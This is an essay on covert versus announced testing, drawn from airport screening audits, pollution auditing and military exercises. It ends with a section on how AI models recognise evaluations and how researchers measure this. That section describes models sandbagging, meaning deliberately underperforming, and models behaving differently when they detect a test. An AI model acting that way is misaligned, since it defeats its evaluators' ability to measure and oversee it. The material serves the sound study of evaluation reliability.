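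Laboratory results don't give a miss rate for airports, because real bombs are far rarer than one bag in a hundred, screeners have more training than most volunteers, and a missed bomb matters more than a missed target on a screen. The paper on individual differences cites the leaked 95% failure rate from 2015 as an example of how often baggage screeners miss rare targets. The figure is doubtful evidence for this, because those tests concentrated on body scanners and nobody has published how many failures involved a person searching an X-ray image.

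### Threat image projection

Threat image projection software adds threats to the X-ray images of real bags, which gives screeners more targets to find without more testers. Many countries require it, according to Riz à Porta and colleagues.

The FAA planned to start installing the system in April 1998 on 284 existing X-ray machines at 19 large airports. Hardware and software problems led the agency to buy new machines instead, and by March 2000 it had only 30 of them in place, all for testing. The FAA expected the system to keep screeners alert, teach them to find items that are harder to spot, and measure their performance. It would use the measurements to help judge new training methods and set the standards that screening companies had to meet to be certified.

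The software makes *q* in the effort rule much larger. If it adds a threat to one bag in 50, the screener in the earlier example has reason to take care even if she loses only 25 minutes for a miss. Airports could therefore use mild penalties, such as a short refresher course. But when only 2% of images contain a target, searchers still miss a larger share of targets than when half of the images contain one. The experiments give better support for short bursts of frequent threat images with feedback than for a constant low rate.

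*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested whether inserting images with known cancers would help readers find more real ones, and found no improvement over having two people read each image. Because the comparison was with a second reader, inserting images may still be better than doing neither. An airport that can afford only one of these methods should at least consider having a second screener check each image.

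Frequent testing improves screening if screeners can pass only by doing what would also catch an attacker. Projected images don't meet this condition when a screener can spot them without a proper search, for instance from the visible artefacts that Riz à Porta and colleagues found in about a quarter of them. Even perfect images can fail to meet it if the library is small. If a library holds 1,000 images and a screener sees 20 projections a shift, she will have seen 1,000 projections after 50 shifts. She may then remember a particular gun at a particular angle, much as screeners in the 1990s could remember the dynamite with the big clock.

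Even varied and realistic images test only part of the job. They involve no physical object, so they can't test body scanners, pat-downs or hand searches. This software would have recorded a success for the X-ray operator who flagged the mock pipe bomb in the 1980s, without testing the colleague who put the bomb back.

An airport can keep some images out of regular use to test whether its screeners' skill carries over to images they haven't seen. Suppose that after a year their detection rate for the familiar images has risen from 60% to 90%. If they also detect 85% of new images of similar difficulty, most of the skill has carried over, but if they detect only 62%, they have mainly learned to recognise the familiar images. The airport should also count false alarms, because screeners who simply say "yes" more often will detect more of both the familiar and the new images. After the test,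 it would have to retire the new images, because screeners may recognise them the next time.

The FAA's plan made an independent check especially important. If the same images are used to train screeners, measure the benefit of the training and decide whether their employer keeps its certificate, everyone involved has a reason to teach those images. Covert tests with real objects that screeners have never seen provide a more independent check, although each object is unfamiliar to a screener only the first time.

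## Who runs the tests and what happens to the findings

TSA's field teams consisted of airport staff and local recruits, and the screeners they tested worked for the same Federal Security Director. Directors had reasons to prefer good results. Each failure took a screener off a task until he had retrained, and a monthly report from headquarters let Directors see how their airports compared with others. Directors were best placed to make local tests more covert but had little to gain from doing so, though none of this shows that any Director interfered.

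### The rate that reached the White House

GAO found that the detection rates TSA sent to the White House budget office came from these field tests. The headquarters tests gave lower rates at the checkpoint, so the officials who oversee TSA's spending were judging its screeners by the higher of the two figures.

TSA had a legitimate reason to use the field results: they came from airports of every size, while only about 120 of the roughly 440 commercial airports had tests from both kinds of team. But the agency had known since the contractor's tests in 2015 that the field results tended to be too high, and it had less reason to hurry a correction because the error made it look good. It did not tell the budget office that it was reviewing the quality of the results until October 2018, a year into GAO's audit, and it expected to have new measures by fiscal year 2020.

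### When the check becomes a target

At first, TSA used the comparison between field and headquarters teams informally. In fiscal year 2018, it began using the comparison as a criterion in the annual evaluations of Federal Security Directors and the regional directors above them. The two rates had to stay within TSA's limit for both checkpoint and checked baggage screening.

This was a better incentive than a reward for high local rates would have been, because a Director who inflated her local results would only widen the gap. But she could also close the gap without making any test more accurate. In the earlier example, screeners find 90% of items when they recognise a test and 50% when they don't, and they recognise half of the field tests and none of the headquarters tests.

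| What the Director does | Field rate | Headquarters rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| Makes the field tests fully covert | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Tips screeners off about half of the headquarters tests | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Leaves the field tests recognisable but makes the items harder to find | 50% | 50% | 0 |

TSA wanted Directors to make their tests covert. This would close the gap between the Directors' results and the only accurate rate TSA has. Tipping off screeners about the tests behind that rate would also close the gap, but it would make the rate inaccurate. Using harder items in the Directors' tests could close it too, because the error they add would offset the existing one. An official who sees only the gap can't tell which of these has happened. Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become unreliable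 once people have a reason to aim at it.

Directors also had the opportunity, because they were among the first to know about a headquarters test. Local coordinators knew which of their own tests would count, because TSA compared only the first four tests of each scenario at an airport and had the airports label those four in the database.

No public evidence shows that a Director did any of this. TSA officials reported in early 2018 that the gap had narrowed, which happened just as the comparison became part of the evaluations. Outsiders can't check which set of rates changed. If the field rates fell, local tests probably became more covert or harder. If the headquarters rates rose, screeners may have improved, or somebody may have warned them.

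The criterion was also unfair to Directors at individual airports, because a gap based on a few tests is mostly due to chance. Suppose each team runs 12 tests of one kind at an airport, the true detection rate is 60% for both, and the limit is 10 percentage points. Chance alone would push the gap over the limit 53% of the time. With 100 tests by each team, it would do so about 13% of the time. A Director who fails for no reason she can find may be more tempted to interfere than one who trusts the measure. The comparison worked much better nationally, because thousands of tests averaged out the noise and no single Director could do much to change the result.

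### An experiment with pollution auditors

The headquarters testers didn't depend on local Directors, but they still belonged to Security Operations, the office that ran the checkpoints. It is hard to learn from airports how much this connection matters, because nobody has randomly assigned testers to different employers.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tried something similar with pollution auditors and reported the result in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Certain factories in Gujarat, India, had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor who reported high emissions risked losing a customer.

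The researchers randomly chose some factories to stay in this system and changed the rules for the others. Each factory under the new rules was randomly assigned an auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors went back to repeat some of the auditors' readings. Later in the experiment, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. Under the new rules, false reports of compliance became much rarer, and the factories then polluted less. The drop in pollution suggests that the factories had been polluting partly because they could count on a favorable audit.

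The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors and how much from the repeated readings or the accuracy bonus. The comparison with airports is also loose, because Gujarat's auditors wrote down false numbers, while TSA's field teams seem to have recorded honest results of tests that screeners could recognise. Moving the testers to another office would not have helped much if they had kept using the same suitcase. Still, TSA's headquarters teams played the same role as the inspectors who repeated the readings, and the experiment is good evidence that such checks can work as part of a wider reform. But TSA's Directors still ran most of the tests, whereas the auditors' customers in Gujarat no longer had any influence over who tested them.

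### The red team before September 2001

Even an honest test does not improve security if nobody acts on the result. Bogdan Dzakovic, a team leader in the Federal Aviation Administration's red team, said this happened in the years before September 2001. He filed a whistleblower complaint after the attacks and testified to the 9/11 Commission in 2003. According to Dzakovic, his team had got through airport security with alarming ease and had reported this to its managers. He alleged that instead of fixing the problems, the managers told the team not to write up some findings and not to retest airports where it had found the worst weaknesses. He said that the agency had also begun to warn airports before tests.

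The US Office of Special Counsel, which handles disclosures by federal whistleblowers, referred Dzakovic's complaint to the Transportation Department for investigation. In 2003 the office reported that the investigation had confirmed gross mismanagement of the red team and a resulting danger to the public. This finding supports the core of his account, but mismanagement is a weaker charge than deliberate suppression, since an agency can also fail to act on a warning because of poor record-keeping and unclear responsibility.

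Other former FAA agents agree with him. Steve Elson gave CBS News a similar account of the red team's results soon after the attacks. In September 2026, a former FAA special agent told CBS News that the attacks should never have happened because the government knew about the vulnerabilities (*Is the TSA making airport security more convenient*, 2026). These witnesses had direct knowledge, but they were also critics of the same agency and may have influenced one another.

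Acting on the red team's findings may not have stopped the hijackers. Investigators believe they used short knives, which passengers could legally carry on board at the time. Screeners who found every mock bomb would still have had to let such knives through. A red team that tests whether screeners enforce the rules can miss a weakness in the rules themselves.

### From a finding to a repair

TSA inherited the problem of getting someone to act on test results. The Council on Foreign Relations quotes an earlier GAO finding that TSA headquarters did not require Federal Security Directors to carry out the recommendations that followed local covert tests, and did not track whether they had. Testing without such a requirement is still useful, because screeners who fail retrain and the results inform managers, so the Council goes too far in calling it "pointless". But headquarters could hardly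 learn which remedies worked without knowing which airports had tried them. TSA later introduced improvement plans for each airport, and in January 2017 it issued guidance for monitoring them.

Knowing about a weakness was often easier than fixing it. Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says* reported that TSA's own tests had already shown failures like those the Inspector General found in 2015. But TSA retrained every screener only after the outside audit. This one case suggests that an independent tester can be valuable even when it finds nothing new, because its report is harder for the agency to ignore.

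TSA itself concluded in 2015 that its way of handling weaknesses was too scattered and that nobody was clearly accountable for repairs. Inspection could find a problem but had no authority to make other offices help solve it. The agency therefore set up the Security Vulnerability Management Process:

1. Inspection, or another office that has found a weakness, submits it.
2. A committee of senior officials reviews it if it threatens the whole transport system or TSA's mission. A working group drawn from TSA's offices reviews the rest.
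3. The reviewing group assigns an "owner", the office that plans and leads the repair.
4. The group closes the case once it judges that the remaining risk is one TSA is willing to accept.

By September 2018 Inspection had submitted nine weaknesses, three of them directly related to checkpoint or baggage screening. According to GAO's summary, the process had formally resolved none of the nine, but according to the full audit, TSA had closed one two years after its submission because the responsible office had changed a policy. The other eight had been open for four months to two and a half years. Five of these already had owners, and repairs were in progress for three of the five. The remaining three had waited four, five and seven months for an owner, and got one only in September 2018, during GAO's audit.

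TSA officials blamed the delays on the number of offices involved, the difficulty of technical solutions and changes of staff. One repair had stalled for more than two years because of personnel changes in the office in charge. Some delay is understandable, since replacing a scanner takes longer than retraining a person. But TSA needs no new technology to decide which office should fix a problem, so seven months is a long time for that step.

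The open cases also make TSA look less active than it was. Inspection helped other offices with temporary measures while they worked on permanent ones. For example, when tests showed that some of TSA's explosives specialists were using screening equipment incorrectly, airports received interim guidance. TSA also made one of its larger improvements outside the formal process. Early in 2016, an analysis of covert tests by all the testing teams, including the Inspector General's, showed that X-ray operators struggled with certain kinds of images. TSA tried having passengers take large electronic devices out of their bags. Detection improved in the trial, and by September 2018 screeners were using the procedure nationwide.

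GAO made nine recommendations and has since closed all of them as implemented. Two dealt with the repair process. TSA's revised rules of June 2019 give the senior committee 60 days to name an owner and set up an action plan. All three waiting cases would have missed that deadline. Rules from September 2019 add an executive sponsor for each weakness and a quarterly review. If a repair falls behind, the case goes to a group that includes the head of TSA. Since April 2020, Index Testing results have gone into the same process.

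GAO's nine recommendations are separate from the nine weaknesses. GAO closed the recommendations about repair once TSA had written deadlines and supervision into its rules. GAO's follow-up notes don't give the status of the weaknesses themselves, so the public record doesn't show whether the new process fixed them.

### The shoes-on audit of 2025–26

TSA's new deadlines applied to TSA. In the next well-documented case the obstacle was the department above it. Passengers had been taking off their shoes at US checkpoints since 2006, because of Richard Reid's attempted bombing. In July 2025 Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, dropped the rule while the Inspector General, Joseph Cuffari, was auditing checkpoint screening with covert tests. The main events were:

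- **8 July 2025:** Noem's new policy let passengers keep their shoes on. According to WTOP's *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its 'shoes-on' policy* (2026), the department said that it would shorten waiting times and that new technology and other layers of security would maintain standards.
- **26 August 2025:** Cuffari sent Noem a "seven-day letter" about a serious finding from the tests. The law reserves such letters for especially grave problems and gives the head of the department seven days to forward them to Congress.
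- **18 September 2025:** A departmental memo limited the finding to 13 people. Anyone else needed Noem's written permission.
- **1 November 2025:** OIG issued its final report. CBS News reported that the department had sent no technical comments on the draft.
- **30 January 2026:** The department missed the 90-day deadline for a "management decision", in which an agency states whether it agrees with an audit and what it will do.
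- **27 February 2026:** The Wall Street Journal made the finding public. It reported that the new policy had created "significant" security risks, according to Political Wire's *Kristi Noem Created Security Vulnerabilities at Airports* (2026).
- **4 March 2026:** Cuffari told TSA that his office had received no evidence, written or oral, of any action on the recommendations.
- **3 April 2026:** Senator Tammy Duckworth, the senior Democrat on the Senate's aviation subcommittee, demanded that TSA withdraw the policy.
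- **18 November 2026:** At a House hearing, Noem's successor, Markwayne Mullin, said that the change had never put anyone at risk.

According to the newspaper's account, which Duckworth quoted in her letter, the auditors found that some of TSA's body scanners could not scan shoes, so the new policy had "inadvertently created a new security vulnerability". The test results and recommendations are not public.

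It is also unclear how much the restriction kept from TSA's leaders. They were not on the list of 13, and Cuffari wrote that he had been unable to discuss the audit's substance with TSA since 18 September. But according to the full letter in *Duckworth Demands DHS Rescind Noem's Reckless 'Shoes On' Airport Screening Policy*, from the Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth, acting TSA head Ha Nguyen McNeill had testified that she read the final report in November 2025 and agreed with it. Both accounts can be true, because the restriction covered one key finding. McNeill may have read a version without it, or somebody may have shown it to her separately.

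Whether or not McNeill had read everything, TSA could not work on the problem with the people who had found it. If she had, TSA's lack of a formal response by April is harder to explain. If she hadn't, the official responsible for fixing the problem had agreed with a version of the report that lacked its most important finding.

The case also shows the limits of OIG's independence. OIG is outside TSA but inside the department it audits. On 2 March 2026, Cuffari wrote to congressional leaders that the department had "systematically obstructed" his office, and he listed 11 examples (letter attached to Peters, 2026). In one, TSA gave the auditors extracts from a passenger-screening database but no direct access, so they could not check whether the extracts were correct. He also reported that Noem had asked for a list of all his pending work so that she could consider ending some of it.

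Cuffari's letter did not mention the shoes-on audit, and the department disputed his wider complaint. Its general counsel wanted more justification for his requests and warned against "fishing expeditions". The law allows a Secretary to stop an audit to protect national security, but she must give the Inspector General her reasons in writing, and he must inform Congress. Cuffari said he had never received such a notice. Restricting who may read the findings can weaken an audit without triggering these notice requirements.

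### The department's defence and its thousand tests

IBTimes UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning* (2026) summarises the department's reply. Spokespeople called the report misleading and said TSA had taken all the recommended steps. They said the decision rested on careful risk assessments, some from earlier administrations, and cited more than 1,000 red-team tests as evidence that the change had not made airports less safe.

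Some of this is reasonable. A weakness in one scanner doesn't prove that a policy is wrong, because other measures may compensate and shorter queues have benefits. Officials also can't publish classified results to defend themselves. And the loudest critics were political opponents. One was Bennie Thompson, by then the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee. In the committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Thompson Statement on Kristi Noem Endangering Nation's Aviation Security* (2026), he accused Noem of putting politics and her own image above security.

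The claim about the recommendations is weaker. Noem made it under oath, but Cuffari said the department had sent him nothing to support it. TSA may have acted without telling him, but then it could have settled the matter by sending the documents. McNeill's testimony that she agreed with the findings also makes the report hard to dismiss as misleading.

The finding can't be judged from the number of tests alone. The department gave no results for the thousand tests and didn't say how many involved shoes. Suppose that 20 did, and that screeners found 80% of the items in the other 980. If they also found 80% of the items in shoes, the overall detection rate would be 80%. If they found none of them, it would be 78.4%. With 1,000 tests, chance alone can easily move the rate by two points in either direction, so even complete failure on the shoe tests could go unnoticed in the overall rate.

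Tests from before July 2025 took place under the old rule, and later tests need a baseline. To measure the effect of the policy change rather than differences between testing teams, testers would have to carry the same items through the same kind of scanner, some with their shoes on and others with them off.

A much smaller number of well-chosen tests could answer the auditors. If screeners found the item in all of 60 covert tests of the disputed scenario, the exact 95% confidence interval for the detection rate would be 94% to 100%. That would be strong evidence that the weakness was gone, at least for those items and scanners. Duckworth similarly wanted TSA to restore the old rule until it had taken corrective action and OIG had verified the fix by testing.

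The public summaries of the November hearing include no such evidence from Mullin. *Mullin defends TSA shoes-on policy after congressman calls classified briefing 'very concerning'* (Price, 2026) reports that he defended the policy to Representative Eli Crane. He spoke under oath; *Mullin, appearing before Congress, defends his flight to LSU-Texas game* (Santana, 2026) includes a photograph of the witnesses being sworn in. He may have had classified results that supported him. But "never put anyone at risk" is a very strong claim for any screening policy, and the absence of an attack would not prove it, because attacks are rare even when screening is poor.

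### Secrecy before and after a test

Secrecy protects the measurement before a covert test, and afterwards it helps stop attackers from exploiting a weakness before it is repaired. The findings may therefore have to go to someone who shouldn't have known about the test in advance, such as a manager who has to fix the weakness.

TSA and its department have made opposite mistakes. In April 2006 TSA headquarters damaged a measurement by sending a description of the testers to hundreds of people while the tests were still going on. In September 2025 the department withheld a finding from the agency that had to act on it, which may have left a known weakness open for longer.

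Restricting a finding to fewer people reduces the risk of a leak, but it can also delay the repair, which leaves more time for a leak. Suppose each person who knows about a weakness has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in any month. If 50 people know and the repair takes three months, the chance of a leak before the repair is about 14%. If only 13 people know, the chance reaches the same level after eleven and a half months. The smaller group is therefore safer only if the restriction delays the repair by less than about eight and a half months.

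Even this calculation overstates the value of secrecy, because attackers can discover a weakness without a leak. Any passenger could see that shoes now stayed on, and an attacker could have wondered whether the scanners could screen them properly. The restriction also failed to keep the finding secret. A newspaper reported it a little over five months after the memo, while auditors were still waiting for TSA's response.

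The department could have kept the audit's details classified and still given them to TSA's leaders and engineers, who handle such information routinely. It could also have told the public something, as GAO did in 2019 when it described the faults in TSA's tests and the slow repairs without identifying the weaknesses.

Fixing the weaknesses that a covert test finds eventually makes the test less secret. Screeners may not need to know what prompted a new scanner, but training has to show them what they missed. A retest after training should therefore also use items that exploit the same weakness in a way the training didn't cover.

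## Red Flag: an adversarial exercise that everyone knows is an exercise

A covert test depends on secrecy, which TSA and its auditors often failed to keep. Red Flag, a US Air Force exercise in which crews fight a mock air war over Nevada, doesn't need secrecy. The crews know in advance when they will go, where they will fly and who will play the enemy.

### How Red Flag works

Red Flag grew out of the Vietnam War. American pilots shot down only about two enemy aircraft for each one they lost, and many of the losses came in a pilot's first ten combat missions, according to Nellis Air Force Base's *Birds of prey prepare to strike*. Pilots who survived those ten were much more likely to survive the rest. In 1975, Lieutenant Colonel Richard "Moody" Suter therefore proposed that pilots fly their first ten "combat missions" in training, according to the base's *414th Combat Training Squadron "Red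 Flag"*.

The Vietnam finding doesn't by itself prove that experience saves pilots, because weak pilots die sooner and the survivors would be better on average even if nobody had learned. But this effect is probably small. Suppose half of all pilots have a 3% chance of being lost on each mission and the other half 0.5%, and neither group improves. The average risk is 1.75% on the first mission and still 1.6% on the eleventh. A much larger fall would suggest that pilots were learning, unless their missions had also become easier.

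The first Red Flag, in November and December 1975, involved 37 aircraft and 561 people, according to Key.Aero's *Red Flag's big shift*. Thousands of people from 32 American, British and Australian units took part in the February 2026 edition. The range has more than 12,000 square miles of airspace and about 2,200 targets, including mock airfields, vehicle convoys and missile sites, according to Chevalier (2026) in *325th FW leads RF-Nellis 26-1*.

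The visiting crews are the "Blue" side. The "Red" side is mainly Aggressors, Air Force units that specialise in imitating an enemy. The Air Force often hand-picked the early Aggressor pilots and taught them how Soviet fighter pilots trained and thought, according to Leading Edge Airpower's *Red Flag, Realistic Training, and the U.S. Air Force's Way of War* (2015). They could also handle Soviet equipment. There are now seven Aggressor squadrons, including units for air defence, space and information operations.

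Computer models simulate the missiles, and a pilot who loses hears "you're dead" on the radio (In Flight USA's *Red Flag*). Instruments on the range track the aircraft, so crews can replay the fight in a detailed debriefing. A pilot who remembers turning away in time may learn from the recording that he turned too late.

### Why it works without surprise

Blue crews come to learn, so they have little reason to cheat. A warning about an ambush would help them win that day's fight but deprive them of practice. Screeners and their managers have more to lose from a failed test. Red Flag has some of these stakes too, since the February 2026 edition also certified mission commanders.

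A crew also can't work out how to win the fight just from knowing that it is an exercise. A screener who recognises a tester knows whom to search, but a pilot who knows that Aggressors are in the air still has to find them, and they can change their plan when he changes his.

The most important reason is that crews in a real war also expect an attack. A screener, by contrast, sees bag after bag without a bomb, and her attention may be quite different on an ordinary day than during a test. In the earlier formula for the error of a test, (*r* − *f*)(*d*₁ − *d*₀), *r* is 1 for Red Flag because everyone knows about the exercise. If *f* now stands for the share of real fights in which crews are just as alert, it is also close to 1, so the error is small.

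This reasoning fails for an attack on crews who think they are at peace. Red Flag can show how well they fight once they are ready, but not how long they would take to realise that a war had started.

There is little public evidence that Red Flag improves survival in combat. Colonel Eric Winterbottom, who commanded the squadron that runs it, said that former participants often describe their first combat as hard, "but not as hard as Red Flag" (Cummings, in *Red Flag's 50th Anniversary*). These accounts are encouraging, but they come only from survivors, and few of America's recent opponents had a modern air force. GAO found in 2016 that the Air Force did not collect data to assess how effective its training was.

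### How Red Flag can mislead

Red Flag's organisers can adjust the threat to suit what each mission should teach, which makes sense in training because a crew that is shot down in the first two minutes every day learns little. But Blue's losses depend partly on how difficult the organisers made the mission, so a fall from one year to the next may not mean that crews have improved. TSA's failure rates have the same problem when testers change the items they try to get past screeners.

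The imitation of the enemy is also incomplete. According to Leading Edge Airpower, the early Aggressors typically used Soviet tactics only until the aircraft met in a close dogfight, and then "the gloves came off". From that point Blue pilots were fighting skilled Americans, which may have been harder than fighting Soviet pilots but revealed less about how Soviet pilots would behave.

Old equipment on the ground can make an exercise too easy. The Air Force said crews found the 2019 exercise in Alaska, a sister event to the one in Nevada, challenging. But the range's electronic warfare systems were outdated, and *Despite training range flaws, Red Flag-Alaska challenged pilots, Air Force says* (Air Force Times, 2019) suggested that it may have been challenging only because America's most advanced fighters, the F-22 and F-35, were absent.

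The problem extended beyond Alaska. *Military Pilots Aren't Getting the Training Needed to Fight, Watchdog Warns* (2019) reported a government watchdog's warning that outdated, underfunded ranges left pilots in the Asia-Pacific poorly prepared for modern threats. RAND, a research organisation that works for the Air Force, wrote that the service itself had found few ranges, if any, that could give fighter pilots advanced training. In a briefing, the U.S. Air Force (2024) acknowledged that its own capabilities and those of its potential enemies had outgrown its ability to provide realistic training. It wanted upgrades in both Nevada and Alaska.

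Crews who return to the same desert may also remember where the mock missile sites are, much as airport screeners remembered a suitcase. Moving the sites between visits would reduce this advantage. Fear is harder to reproduce, because the safety measures that make Red Flag possible also let pilots expect to survive their mistakes.

The Air Force has tried to make the enemy more realistic. Colonel Tony May, who took command in June 2025 of the squadron that runs the exercise, said his staff had since reviewed every scenario. By February 2026, for the first time in Red Flag's history, most of the Red aircraft were fifth-generation fighters, the newest type in service (Axios' *Inside Red Flag* (2026)). May also said, "This is not a mission rehearsal." The opponents in the scenarios range from China and Russia to invented countries, so the results shouldn't be read as a forecast of any particular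 war.

AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, reported that the February edition ran alongside Bamboo Eagle, an exercise that combines live and simulated forces. Simulation can supply threats that a range doesn't have, but it also makes the result depend more on whether the computer models are right.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

A much larger exercise had already shown how badly such models can fail, and how much the result depends on who controls the enemy. In July and August 2002, U.S. Joint Forces Command ran Millennium Challenge, a mock war set in 2007 that combined live troops with simulations, involved 13,500 people and cost $250 million. Blue had to deal with a rogue commander in an unstable Middle Eastern country. The exercise mainly aimed to assess "rapid decisive operations", a concept for winning wars quickly, partly through better information (U.S.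 Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*).

Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, played the rogue commander. He described the exercise in a classified report that the Pentagon partly released in 2024, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (Van Riper, 2002). Blue had moved forces into the Gulf and sent an ultimatum, so he decided to strike first. He knew that Blue could intercept electronic messages, so he sent the most sensitive ones by courier. The day before Blue's deadline, about two thirds of the aircraft for his planned attack flew a rehearsal, and he saw no reaction from Blue.

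The attack, some of it launched from commercial ships, defeated the simulated American battle group in ten minutes, according to the National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed US Vulnerability Low Tech Warfare* (2024). The controllers then ruled that Red had destroyed only four ships, none of them a major warship or amphibious ship. Van Riper wrote that they had based this number on the fewest ships Blue needed to continue.

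He also listed restrictions on his side, some of them in force before the attack:

- **Night attacks:** Red could not start a significant attack between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m. Under a revision on 29 July, Blue could start combat on land during those hours and Red could only defend itself.
- **Command:** From 29 July the exercise director sent orders to Van Riper's chief of staff instead of to him. Some air-defence units had to switch on their radars and absorb Blue's strikes.
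- **Chemical weapons:** The director refused his request to use them if Blue invaded the mainland.
- **Surrender:** On 5 August the controllers had Red give up two of four disputed islands, because Blue could not gather enough force to take all four.
- **The Red commander:** Blue could not find him, so the controllers scripted his location every day until his planned death on 9 August.

Van Riper concluded that Blue had not beaten a "thinking and adaptive" enemy and that the result was preordained from 31 July at the latest. He thought the event could count only as training.

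### The official explanation

General William Kernan, who headed Joint Forces Command, answered him at a press briefing in September 2002, transcribed in *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He agreed that Red had sunk the fleet but said that the simulation had placed it unrealistically close to shore. The live ships had to use training lanes near the coast, and the software moved their simulated counterparts to the same place, within sight of land. The Navy would normally have stayed over the horizon. The controllers had also switched off some of the simulated ships' defences because these kept attacking civilian traffic.

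These are good reasons not to treat the ten-minute defeat as a forecast of a real battle, but Van Riper's report answers a related objection. Another fault in the models prevented some of Blue's defences from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. A retired naval officer removed every hit by such missiles and found that Blue would have lost only one fewer ship. His correction did not account for the fleet's position or the defences that the controllers had switched off, so it doesn't show how a properly placed fleet would have done.

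The models also gave Blue an unfair advantage. By Van Riper's count, Blue fired 67 more missile-defence interceptors than it could have had in 2007, even if the first 50 had arrived a year early.

Kernan attributed other restrictions to the timetable. The large transport aircraft for the live landings were available for only 36 hours. If Red had used chemical weapons on the landing area, real commanders would have waited or gone elsewhere, but the exercise couldn't do either. Restoring the fleet was also reasonable, because ending the event after a few days would have wasted most of the training for thousands of troops.

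Kernan also argued that Van Riper had judged an experiment as if it were an exercise. *Largest Military Experiment to Test Transformation Theories* (Garamone, 2002) had called the event an experiment before it began, so the distinction wasn't an afterthought. But it weakens Kernan's case, because controllers can reasonably steer the enemy in a training exercise so that troops practise everything they came to practise, while an experiment on whether a concept works must leave the enemy able to defeat it. Major General Dean Cash, who directed the command's experiments, said at the same briefing, "I want the concept to fail. I work real hard to make it fail."

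Kernan denied that anyone had decided the result in advance, and his recommendations give him some support. He recommended only two of the four main concepts, a permanent headquarters staff and a group to coordinate with civilian agencies. A scripted battle can still fairly test how such groups work together, because who wins has little effect on that test. He held back the other two concepts, including "operational net assessment", the intelligence method that was supposed to help Blue understand its enemy.

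Cash said that this method had failed before Red's attack. The controllers expected the strike, but it surprised Blue's staff, who knew they were in an exercise but had not been told what Red would do. This was probably the most useful result of Millennium Challenge, and it came from a move that Red had been free to make.

Cancelling a war game result is dangerous when planners then forget what caused it. In the Japanese war game before the Battle of Midway in 1942, umpires cancelled the sinking of several carriers to avoid offending senior officers, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments* (2002). Japan lost four carriers in the battle. Umpires can put sunken ships back into a game to keep it going, but they should record the original result and investigate it.

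### Best effort and ordinary conduct

If participants try hard and the enemy is realistic, an open exercise shows what they can do at their best. Screeners who miss an item in an announced test will probably miss it on an ordinary day too. Finding it is much weaker evidence of how they perform on ordinary days, when they may be tired or expect to find nothing.

An airport could use both announced and covert tests. In the earlier example, screeners detected 70% of items in local tests and 50% when they did not recognise the testers, but their detection rate when they did recognise them was unknown. The airport could estimate that rate by running an announced round with the same items. A result of 90% would mean that screeners had recognised about half of the local tests. The estimate would be rough, because screeners might try harder in an announced round than when they merely suspected a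 test.

Suppose screeners find 90% of prohibited items when they know they are being tested, but 50% on an ordinary day. An announced test would show only the 90%. The airport needs a covert test that the screeners don't recognise to measure the 50%.

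## How AI models recognise evaluations, and how this is measured

Developers of AI models face a similar choice between announced and covert tests. In an *evaluation*, testers give a model questions or tasks and grade the results. The models discussed here are mostly large language models, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini, which answer in text and can also work as agents that run programs and use websites. Testers don't have to tell a model that it is being tested, but the model reads the whole task, including any cues they have left that it is a test.

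*Capability tests* measure what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a computer network. *Propensity tests* measure what it tends to do, such as whether it would use blackmail to reach a goal. A capability test still works if the model recognises it, provided that the model tries its best and doesn't cheat. It fails if the model *sandbags*, meaning that it deliberately performs below its ability. A propensity test depends more on the model treating the scenario as real. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) note in *EvalDetectBench* that recognising such a test could make a model behave better because it is being tested, or worse because it has worked out that nothing in a simulation has consequences.

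### Recognition and forewarning

*Evaluation awareness* means that an AI model recognises it is being tested, whether or not it says so. This differs from the forewarning a model gets when its training data contain the test. A model trained on a web page with the questions and answers may repeat the right answers without recognising that it is taking a test. Its score is then too high, and the remedy is to write new questions rather than make the test look more realistic.

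A model that has read how researchers build safety tests may recognise a test it has never seen. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that such knowledge can make models behave more safely in tests, even when they never mention being tested. Writing new questions wouldn't solve this problem, because the model has learned about the method rather than the answers.

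### Telling tests from real conversations

Joe Needham and colleagues ran the first systematic experiment on evaluation awareness, reported in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). According to Li and colleagues, nine leading models read 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and classified each as coming from an evaluation or from real use. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, gives the human score as about 0.92, so people did better than the models overall.

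These scores are values of the *area under the curve*, or AUC, where the curve plots correct detections against false alarms. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains the AUC as a success rate on pairs, meaning the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen evaluation as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

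Suppose a model gives three evaluations ratings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and three real conversations ratings of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. Pairing each evaluation with each conversation gives nine pairs. The evaluation rated 0.8 scores higher than all three conversations, and the other two evaluations each score higher than two, so the AUC is 7/9, or about 0.78.

If the wording of the question raised every rating by 0.2, the model would rate four transcripts above 0.5 instead of three, but the order of the transcripts and the AUC would stay the same. Li and colleagues chose the AUC partly for this reason, since a question that mentions evaluations may make a model more likely to judge that a transcript is one. The question could still affect the AUC if it raised the ratings of some transcripts more than others.

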